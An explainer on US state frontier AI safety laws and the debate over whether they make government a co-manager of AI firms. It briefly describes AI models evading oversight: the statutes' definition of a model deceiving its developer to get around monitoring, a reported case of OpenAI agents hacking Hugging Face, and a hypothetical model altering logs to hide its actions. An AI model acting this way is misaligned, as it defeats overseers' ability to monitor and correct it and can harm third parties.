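# Do state AI laws make government a co-manager of private companies? The overreach objection and the replies to it

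## What do state frontier AI laws require, and of whom?

State frontier AI laws require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to a state agency. Most of the laws also protect employees who raise concerns. California enacted the first in September 2025. New York and Illinois have followed, and a similar bill failed in Utah in March 2026. Critics say these laws make government a co-manager of private firms by giving it a share in decisions that belong to the firms' executives. Defenders answer that the laws require little more than that companies disclose information and keep their promises. The dispute is partly about political principle, but much of it depends on which companies the laws cover and exactly what they require.

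### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have imposed safety and shutdown duties on developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which drew on the work of an expert group on frontier AI that had advised the governor. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a client note from the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 1047 as the stricter bill. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that SB 53 left out the "kill switch" and third-party audits of earlier proposals. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments then confined the safety-plan duty to large developers and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that do actual harm. Another analysis,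 from the California Legislature, adds that the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, contractors lost whistleblower protection, and risk assessments of models in internal use became confidential. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

In its findings, the California legislature gives transparency as the statute's purpose and adds that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The operative sections do not impose a general duty of care.

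### Which companies the laws cover

The three enacted laws share most of their definitions, often word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as a single regulatory template, and the texts support that reading.

The enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer does later. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a *frontier developer*. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers, so a start-up that crossed the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold would have far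 fewer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two thresholds.

In practice the laws cover a handful of firms. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (June 2025) named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the developers that New York's bill would cover, and Legal Examiner's *Illinois' New AI Law Starts January 2027* gives the same five for Illinois. These names rest on outside judgement, because there is no official list yet and developers seldom publish their computing totals. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run of 10^26 operations, even if it hasn't finished the run. Models have now reached that size, so explainers that still say the laws bind nobody for now are wrong. New York and Illinois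 will each publish a register of the large developers that have filed with the state, which should make coverage easier to check from 2027.

### Which dangers count

The laws concern a narrow class of danger. *Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

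- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes bias and copyright, which make up much of the wider debate about AI. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price, however large, does not count as property damage.

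A *critical safety incident* triggers a report. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. It also covers loss of control over a model, and unauthorized access to or theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), but only if death or bodily injury results. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is harmed, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

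If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident under the wording of the California, New York or Illinois laws. This is an odd result, because many readers would rank such a theft among the most serious incidents.

### What a company must publish

A large developer's central duty is to write, implement, comply with and publish a *safety framework*, which the three statutes call a "frontier AI framework". This document sets out the developer's protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework must address ten topics, including the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside evaluators, its security for unreleased weights, and its handling of risks from models it uses in-house. The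 company decides how to address each topic. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification. Little of this was new in kind for the biggest firms. According to the California findings, the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

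Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, say how far outside evaluators took part, and describe what else it did to follow its framework. The report can be part of a system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a model.

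The company may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk, and large developers may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. A statement is not a violation if it was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith, so an honest, reasonable forecast that turns out wrong should not break the law.

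### What a company must tell the state

Other information goes to officials and stays confidential. In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The ordinary report need only give the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the model was in internal use. New York and Illinois keep the 24-hour rule but shorten the 15-day deadline to 72 hours, counted from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened.

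A large developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. In California the company may choose another reasonable schedule and notify the state, but in New York the state office has to agree to the schedule.

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests in all three states. The public gets an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about incidents, first due in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Each law also lets a company comply by following a federal reporting rule that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter.

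California bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent these reports. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents; others must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Illinois copied the protections and the internal channel but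 not this rule on proof, and New York's act has no whistleblower section.

### Enforcement

Only the state Attorney General can sue for the main penalties. In California, these are up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. They apply when a large developer makes a false statement the law prohibits or fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or comply with its own framework. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation and a $3 million maximum for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold for large developers, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and the likely defendants are far bigger.

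The penalty clauses apply only to *large* frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must still report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but it faces no fine under these acts if it fails to. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. In California, employees can sue over retaliation.

### How New York, Illinois and Utah depart from California

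New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December and negotiated amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the amendments replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law. They removed a separate coverage test, based on whether the computing for a model had cost more than $100 million, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but they kept the 72-hour deadline.

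A dedicated office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, administers New York's final act. The office can write rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, a power with no close counterpart in SB 53. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. Large developers also pay a share of the office's costs. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's codified version.

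Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027 as its effective date, but much of the act starts later. In 2027 large developers need a disclosure statement much like New York's. The requirements to publish a framework and have an annual independent audit begin on 1 January 2028. Neither of the other states requires such an audit. The act sets no separate starting date for the release report, although a large developer's report has to summarize assessments made under a framework, which Illinois will not require until 2028. Companies that already publish a framework for California can presumably use that one.

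Utah's HB 286, from Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, followed the same pattern but called the safety framework a "public safety plan." It would also have required a child protection plan from large developers with widely used chatbots that minors were likely to use. The bill would have extended whistleblower protection to all of a frontier developer's employees, and it would have counted unauthorized access to model weights, or their accidental release, as an incident even if no one was hurt.

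The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), as introduced, would have allowed fines of up to $1 million for a large developer's first breach of any of its publication, reporting or honesty duties. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* reported fines of up to $3 million for violations that caused harm or fell outside ethical guardrails, but the bill has no such condition. The substitute that the Legislature received nine days later kept the same penalties and added an account for spending penalty money on enforcement.

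A committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) backed the substitute 8–0 on 27 January. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* shows that the bill got no further than the House floor, where members "circled" it, or put it on hold, on 5 February. The White House had campaigned against it. The Better Utah Institute's tracker shows it back in the House Rules Committee on 3 March, and Utah PTA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) lists it as filed, without passage, on 6 March.

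The table below follows the enacted texts and, for Utah, the substitute bill.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | Utah HB 286, first substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | At least 10^26 operations |
| Large developer (annual revenue) | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | At least $500 million |
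| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 1 January 2028 | Yes, plus a child protection plan for large chatbots |
| Report at model release | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable summaries | Yes, large developers only |
| Incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
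| Ban on false statements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including misleading omissions |
| Whistleblower section | Yes, for safety staff | No | Yes, for safety staff | Yes, for all employees |
| Disclosure statement on file with the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year, from 1 January 2027 | No |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes, every year from 1 January 2028 | No |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
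| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; the office for filing failures | Attorney General; the agency for filing failures | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for filing failures | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for filing failures | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
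| Status in late 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with main duties from 2028 | Failed in March 2026 |

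## What does the co-management objection claim, and who makes it?

HB 286, a failed Utah bill, drew one of the plainest statements of the co-management objection. On 10 February 2026, two weeks after the House committee backed the bill, Sean Urwin posted a critique titled "HB 286: Government Overreach in AI Development". It appears beside the bill's text on the page *H.B. 286 Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* at WritingPartners, a site where readers comment on documents. The critique gives the position of the Libertas Institute, a free-market think tank in Utah. Urwin may not have written it, since he also posted a newspaper column there by two other people.

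Libertas agrees that lawmakers are right to care about safety and children, but it objects that HB 286 relies on "broad paperwork mandates, public disclosures, and big penalties". It argues that the duty to publish safety plans and risk summaries goes beyond transparency, and that the bill "compels public narratives about internal risk judgments, backed by million-dollar penalties". Libertas expects companies to respond by delaying useful updates, filtering anything controversial or leaving Utah.

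"Co-manager" describes the argument of the critics in the Utah dispute, but none of them seems to have used the word. A closer phrase comes from Garet Garrett, a critic of the New Deal, who warned in 1938 of a transfer of "the ultimate power of initiative" from private enterprise to government. *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, by the free-market advocacy group Taxpayers Protection Alliance, borrows his line. But the Alliance's own example of coercion is a federal action, the Defense Department's decision in February 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

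### The argument in four steps

The critics seldom set the argument out in order, but their statements fit together like this:

1. Decisions about how to design, test and release a product belong to a firm's owners and the managers they appoint.
2. Frontier AI laws give officials a say in those decisions, because a company must write down its judgements about risk, publish them, and face penalties if it departs from them.
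3. Officials have neither the knowledge nor the incentives to use that say well.
4. The laws therefore overreach, even if their sponsors call them transparency laws.

Few people hold the opening premise without limits. Fraud law, product liability and workplace safety rules already restrict what managers may decide, and the critics of HB 286 did not propose repealing them. In practice, the premise is a presumption that the state should stay out of development unless it has a strong reason to step in. Utah Senate majority leader Kirk Cullimore took roughly this position in January 2026, when he told Deseret News that the state should have a "super light touch on the technology and the development of AI". He worried that HB 286 would influence how companies create future models, whereas Utah had previously dealt with the effects of existing ones.

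Some supporters of regulation also presume that government should leave AI development to companies. According to Cabrera's *'States must act'*, Governor Spencer Cox told technology executives that government should not tell companies how to develop AI but must get involved once they offer sexualized chatbots to children.

The claim that officials get a say is harder to establish, because nothing in HB 286 would have let an official choose a training method or block a release. Libertas argues instead that the threat of fines gives officials indirect influence. Where the statute's terms are vague, a company's lawyers will advise it to avoid anything that might count as a violation, and managers will then build a more cautious product without any official ordering them to.

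Libertas considers two terms in HB 286 too vague, "severe emotional distress" and "material modification", and the bill defines neither. The first complaint applies only to Utah's bill, because the distress standard was part of its child-safety provisions, which the three enacted laws lack. The second applies to all four texts, since each requires a company to republish its safety framework after a material change.

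Other critics raise different objections. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns about the exposure of trade secrets, and Libertas's remark about compelled narratives suggests a compelled-speech claim. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objects to the authority New York gives its executive agencies.

### Hayek and the limits of official knowledge

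The premise about knowledge goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", which argued that the facts needed to run an economy are never all gathered in one place. Each person knows something about local circumstances, such as an idle machine or a customer about to switch suppliers, and much of this changes before anyone could report it to a planner. An authority that tried to direct production would therefore always know less than the people it directed. Prices solve part of this problem, because people can buy less of a scarce good when its price rises without knowing what caused the shortage.

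Critics of AI regulation apply the argument to AI laboratories. The engineers who train a model know which test results they trust and which fixes are likely to break something else, while an official who reads a summary months later does not. Cicero Institute's *Rejecting AI Planning* makes the comparison with economic planning in its title, and R Street Institute's *R Street Testimony in Support of OH House Bill 392* recommends that policy on new technology start from "patience and humility". Utah's AI office accepts part of the point. One of its objectives, listed in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, is to observe and learn, because "we can't regulate what we don't understand".

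Hayek's argument is strongest against an official who prescribes how to build a model or decides whether it is safe enough to release. It has less force against a duty to disclose. An office that doesn't understand an industry has a reason to ask it for information, and a company that writes its own safety framework draws on its engineers' knowledge. Hayek also accepted some safety regulation, writing in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that rules requiring precautions with poisonous substances were compatible with competition. Finally, a model's price reflects how useful customers find it but reflects little of the harm to outsiders, such as the potential victims of a cyberattack, who take no part in the sale.

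According to the premise about incentives, officials tend to be too cautious because they take the blame for a disaster they allow but may never hear from the people a delayed product would have helped. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank in Washington, adds that large companies may gain from a sense of crisis, and describes the "entanglement of government and industry" as the most imminent source of risk.

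But managers have incentives too. Representative Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of HB 286, argued that competition had pushed an AI company to rush out the version of its chatbot that a 16-year-old used before his suicide. Whether or not he was right about that case, to win the argument critics need to show that officials would do worse than managers who are racing their rivals.

### Punishing harm instead

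The critics mainly propose punishing people who cause harm, under laws that apply whether or not those people used AI. Libertas asks for standards that are "outcome based, technology neutral, and workable in the real world". In the column that Urwin posted, Utah newspaper columnist Renae Cowley drew an analogy to drunk driving: "The DUI driver is prosecuted, not the distillery or automaker." She was writing about a separate bill on sexual deepfakes. She and her co-author disclosed that they represented companies with interests in the legislation they discussed.

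Bloomberg Government's *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* gives a more precise version of the objection. The bill would have banned social scoring by AI, but a company could still have scored people in the same way by other means. The commentary argues that if the scoring is harmful, the law should ban the scoring itself.

The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, goes further and wants to limit what the state can restrict. It opposed two Michigan bills. One would have required developers to assess risks, undergo outside audits and publish their safety protocols, and the other would have created new felonies for the criminal use, development or distribution of AI. The center instead proposed a "right to compute" law, which would make the state justify restrictions on how people use computing power. Its opposition to the new felonies fits the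 preference for general law, since prosecutors can already charge someone who uses an AI model to commit fraud.

This alternative has advantages. A court that looks at an actual injury doesn't have to guess which risks will matter, and a developer whose products hurt nobody has no paperwork to file. But Cowley's analogy is weaker than it looks, because the government regulates carmakers and distillers as well as prosecuting drunk drivers. Federal law sets safety standards for cars and requires manufacturers to report defects, and a distillery needs a federal permit to operate.

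Some of the dangers these laws address also involve no guilty user, so a rule that punishes only misuse would have nobody to punish. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in what the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* describes as a loss-of-control incident.

Developer liability could fill that gap. David Sacks, the chair of the president's science and technology advisory council, made this case in September 2026. According to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down whenever they liked and did not need "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". He argued that companies already face heavy damages if their products enable a serious cyberattack, and that customers avoid models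 that behave unpredictably.

Liability works poorly when the damage is larger than the company can pay, and compensation does little for people who have died. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that design decisions belong to managers. In many US states, someone who sues over a defective design must show that the manufacturer could have chosen a reasonable and safer one. A jury then compares designs, which is a more direct judgement on engineering than anything in HB 286. A defender of liability can fairly reply that the jury judges the design only after an injury, with the evidence in front of it. But a defender who says this accepts that outsiders may judge a company's design decisions, and disputes only when they should do so.

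Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) take a middle position in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers as companies rather than be organized around particular models or uses. Ball later joined the White House's science and technology office, so support for regulating developers has not come only from people hostile to the industry.

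### The fight over HB 286

Fiefia, a former Google employee, expected the charge of overreach. Cabrera (2026) reported in *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* that he had already removed a mandatory third-party audit and the creation of safety protocol standards from the bill. He told the committee that HB 286 contained "no government pre-approval, no micromanaging algorithms" and did not touch development. He said that companies had already promised to work on safety protocols and that the state was asking them to post those protocols publicly.

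TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, called the bill "overly prescriptive" and complained that it combined child safety with highly technical rules for frontier models. Most commenters at the hearing supported the bill, and the committee approved it without dissent.

Kevin Frazier, a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, told Deseret News that AI companies had already shown they could respond quickly to market pressure. He urged the state to help residents make informed decisions instead of legislating from "speculative fears". He also argued that Fiefia's bills blamed AI for deeper mental health problems among young people. He was commenting on both HB 286 and a separate chatbot bill, and his worry that the state would control what information users can get from AI applies more to the chatbot bill.

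Cullimore distinguished between the same two bills. He expected the Senate to support HB 438, the chatbot bill, because it dealt with consumer protection. PRIA (2026), a legislative tracking service, lists him as a co-sponsor of that bill. He said HB 286 needed work but did not reject it outright.

White House officials then spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and offered no changes that would make it acceptable, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 12 February the White House sent Cullimore a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), in which the Office of Intergovernmental Affairs said it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo gives no legal argument and names no provision. When reporters asked Senator Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor,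 about the administration's reasons, he mentioned national security but did not elaborate, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

A week before the memo, House majority leader Casey Snider moved to circle the bill, which put it on hold (Utah Public Radio, 2026). The White House had probably begun talking privately with Fiefia by then, if the Axios source was right about the timing. Federal pressure is therefore a likely cause of the hold, although Snider's own reasons are unclear.

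PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) both report that the bill died in the Senate, which it never reached. The error may come from confusion with HB 438, which passed the House 68–1 and fell three votes short in the Senate.

Several conservatives defended HB 286. In the Washington Examiner article *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that the bill would not create a new agency, "micromanage technical design choices" or let private lawyers sue. The bill's text supports most of this, but employees could have sued over retaliation, and Utah's existing AI office would have gained some new powers. The office could have written rules on how to report incidents,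 and companies would have needed its agreement to report on internal risks less often than every three months. It would also have recommended changes to the law every year, so the fear of later expansion has some basis.

Fiefia could also point to public opinion. A January poll found that more than 90 percent of Utah voters supported each part of HB 286, but two groups that favour AI safety laws, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, had commissioned it. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) cited an Institute for Family Studies survey in which more than 70 percent of Utah voters wanted AI companies to face serious liability for significant damage. That finding helps the bill less than the article suggests, because many of the bill's critics prefer liability too. The dispute did Fiefia no obvious harm with Republican voters. In June he unseated a state senator in the party's primary with 69.5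 percent of the vote.

### Objecting to control and objecting to fifty rulebooks

Much of the opposition to state AI laws rests on a different complaint, that fifty states could write fifty sets of rules and companies would have to comply with all of them. This patchwork complaint concerns who makes the rules and how many versions exist. If Congress enacted HB 286's requirements word for word and barred the states from adding their own, the patchwork complaint would disappear but the co-management objection would remain. It might even become stronger, because a developer could no longer avoid the rules by moving to another state.

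President Trump's executive order of December 2025 contains both ideas. He objected to regulation by any government when he wrote that AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", and then blamed "excessive State regulation" in particular. The practical measures all concern the states. Trump directed the Justice Department to sue states over burdensome AI laws, on grounds including interstate commerce, and told the Commerce Department to identify those laws within 90 days, according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order*. States with laws on the list could also lose some federal broadband funding. The order excludes child safety laws from its proposed pre-emption of state rules, as the law-firm analysis in Mondaq's *White House AI Policy Update* points out, yet the administration opposed a Utah bill that included a child protection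 plan.

The interstate commerce argument starts from Congress's constitutional power to regulate trade between the states. Courts have inferred from this power that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or place a clearly excessive burden on interstate trade. Developers offer the same model across the country, so a rule in one state can affect what people everywhere receive. That effect alone probably does not make the rule invalid. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that changed how farmers in other states raised pigs. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call that the order relied on "faulty legal theories". Even if courts accept the interstate commerce argument, it cannot support the co-management objection, because it assumes that Congress may regulate what the states may not.

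The White House never explained which complaint it had against HB 286. The word "unfixable" fits the patchwork complaint better, because no amendment can turn a state law into a federal one. Fiefia could, however, have removed duties that interfered with management. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* argues that the campaign against the bill contradicted Sacks's stated policy goals.

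Many critics hold both views. Adam Thierer of R Street, for example, urged Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* to use its power over interstate commerce to create a national market for AI, and also warned it against "European-style regulation". The table sorts the main critics by the reasons they have given.

| Critic | Objects to government control over development | Objects to differing state rules |
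|---|---|---|
| Libertas Institute | Yes | Not a ground of its HB 286 critique |
| Kirk Cullimore | Yes, though he supported rules on chatbot use | Partly; he feared a conflict with the executive order |
| Kevin Frazier | Yes; he prefers market pressure and informed users | Treats the division of AI policy between the states and Congress as a separate question |
| R Street Institute | Yes | Yes |
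| Mackinac Center | Yes | Not a ground of its case against the Michigan bills |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | Yes, including control by the federal government | Yes |
| Cato Institute | Yes, in its criticism of federal power | Not a ground of that criticism |
| David Sacks | Yes, in his remarks on federal approval | Yes |
| OpenAI | Less clearly; it has backed some federal duties | Has sought credit in California for following another rulebook |

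Frazier's entry draws on his testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, in which he called the division of issues between the states and the federal government a "seemingly perpetual inquiry". The evidence on OpenAI comes partly from The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, which reports that the company asked California to treat it as compliant because it had signed a European code of conduct. The same article names Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as an opponent of California's efforts to regulate AI. His opposition alone does not show whether he objects to government control, to a patchwork of state laws, or to both, and it is even weaker evidence of his firm's position.

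Cato applies the co-management objection to the federal government. It argues that the government can already put heavy pressure on AI companies without published criteria or a specific statute. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The government lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. In a separate article, the Cato Institute (2026) attacked proposals for the government to take ownership stakes in AI firms. A critic who worries about government control should find the export restriction and the ownership proposals far more alarming than a published safety plan.

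In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but left them free to regulate how AI is used, according to AI Central's *Free to Build*. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze.

The two representatives then introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would bar state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which made up most of HB 286, and replace them with federal duties that in some respects go further than California's. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly independent audits. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the pseudonymous newsletter Amuse on X, explains that federally licensed outside bodies would judge whether the very largest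 developers' frameworks were adequate. Trahan has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand.

Someone who objects only to a patchwork has good reason to welcome that bill, but someone who objects to co-management should like it less than SB 53, because an outsider with a federal licence would assess the substance of a company's plan. Amuse on X makes both objections. Its author wants Congress to write the rules but fears that too few licensed assessors would create a bottleneck that kept new companies out.

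Cox has moved in the opposite direction. In February he said that regulation "should be left to the states". Gehrke (2026), in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*, reported that by September Cox was asking Congress for a national framework with mandatory safety reports and whistleblower protection. So he was willing to accept a single federal rulebook, and he wanted it to include two of the main duties in the bill that the White House had called unfixable.

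## Who decides how a model is built and released?

The co-management objection assumes that decisions about designing, testing and releasing a product belong to a firm's managers. One way to tell whether a law takes those decisions away is to look at what happens when the managers and the government disagree. If the managers can go ahead anyway, the government may influence the decision but does not share in making it.

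### A scale of government control

Some kinds of regulation leave managers far more to decide than others. The table lists them in order, starting with the kind that leaves the most.

| Kind of control | What the government does | Example | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Makes a company reveal facts but leaves its conduct alone | Companies listed on US stock exchanges must publish annual reports | The company |
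| Required planning | Makes a company write a plan for a risk and follow it, but lets the company choose what the plan says | Meat plants must write and follow their own food-safety plans | The company, as long as it follows its plan |
| Performance standards | Sets a result that a product must achieve and lets the company choose how | New cars must meet federal crash standards, and carmakers certify this themselves | The company, unless the product falls short |
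| Prior approval | Forbids a release until an official permits it | The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before its maker can sell it | The official |
| A share in ownership or votes | Holds shares, board seats or a veto inside the company | The federal government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets the president veto some of the company's decisions | The owners, including the government |

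The order reflects who has the final say, not cost. A demanding crash standard can cost a company far more than a quick approval.

The control that comes with government ownership also varies widely. When the federal government agreed in August 2025 to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, it took no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters, so Intel's managers still decide which chips to sell. The government holds only one share of U.S. Steel, but the president can use it to stop the company from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh.

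The power to halt a product already on sale, such as through a recall order, falls between performance standards and prior approval, because the company can launch without permission but an official can later take the product off the market.

### A release under SB 53

Suppose Larkspur, a fictional company with $2 billion in annual revenue, decides to train a frontier model in California. The rules it must follow appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws. Larkspur becomes a large frontier developer as soon as the training run starts. SB 53 does not require it to get a licence for the run or to tell the state that the run has begun.

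Larkspur does need a safety framework that describes the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the company chooses those thresholds. It might treat a model as dangerous in biology if novices using it complete a laboratory procedure much more often than novices with only a search engine, or it might pick a laxer test. The framework must also describe how Larkspur incorporates national and international standards, but the act doesn't require it to adopt any particular one. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

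State officials can read the thresholds on Larkspur's website at the same time as the public. No agency has to approve the framework, and none can send it back for revision. The Attorney General could sue if Larkspur left out thresholds altogether, because the act penalizes a failure to publish a compliant document. It is less clear how little detail a court would accept.

Larkspur then chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides how much to involve outside evaluators, although its framework must describe the company's approach to using them. Meanwhile, its engineers start using the unreleased model to write code. The Office of Emergency Services receives a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, and only staff with a specific need to know may see it. The act gives the office no power to demand the underlying results, repeat the tests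 or tell Larkspur to run different ones.

Suppose the model crosses the biology threshold, and Larkspur has promised in its framework to add a filter for dangerous biological questions before releasing any model that does. No official can require a better filter, but Larkspur can't leave the filter out, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. If managers conclude that the filter blocks too much legitimate research, they can amend the framework, but they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of the change. As worded, the act seems to let them release the model before they publish the new version, although their transparency report would have to summarize the steps they took under the framework.

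Larkspur also sets the release date. It must publish the transparency report by the time it releases the model, but there is no waiting period for officials to read the report and object. Giving outside testers early access does not count as deployment under the act, so the company can hear their views before it publishes anything. If the report is misleading, or if Larkspur skipped the filter it promised, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.05 percent of Larkspur's revenue.

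The act's penalty section provides only for fines and does not mention injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. The Attorney General might still be able to get an injunction under California's general unfair-competition law, which allows them against unlawful business practices, because SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. A judge might then order Larkspur to install the filter before selling the model, but the judge would be enforcing a safeguard that Larkspur had chosen.

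Two months after the release, Larkspur's engineers discover that the model has been altering logs to hide its actions from the company's monitoring system. If this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, Larkspur must report it as a critical safety incident. The company decides whether to withdraw the model, restrict it, or repair it while customers keep using it. The Office of Emergency Services must review the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, federal officials or other state agencies, but it can't order a shutdown. If lives are in imminent danger, Larkspur must alert the police or another suitable authority, which can use any emergency powers it already has.

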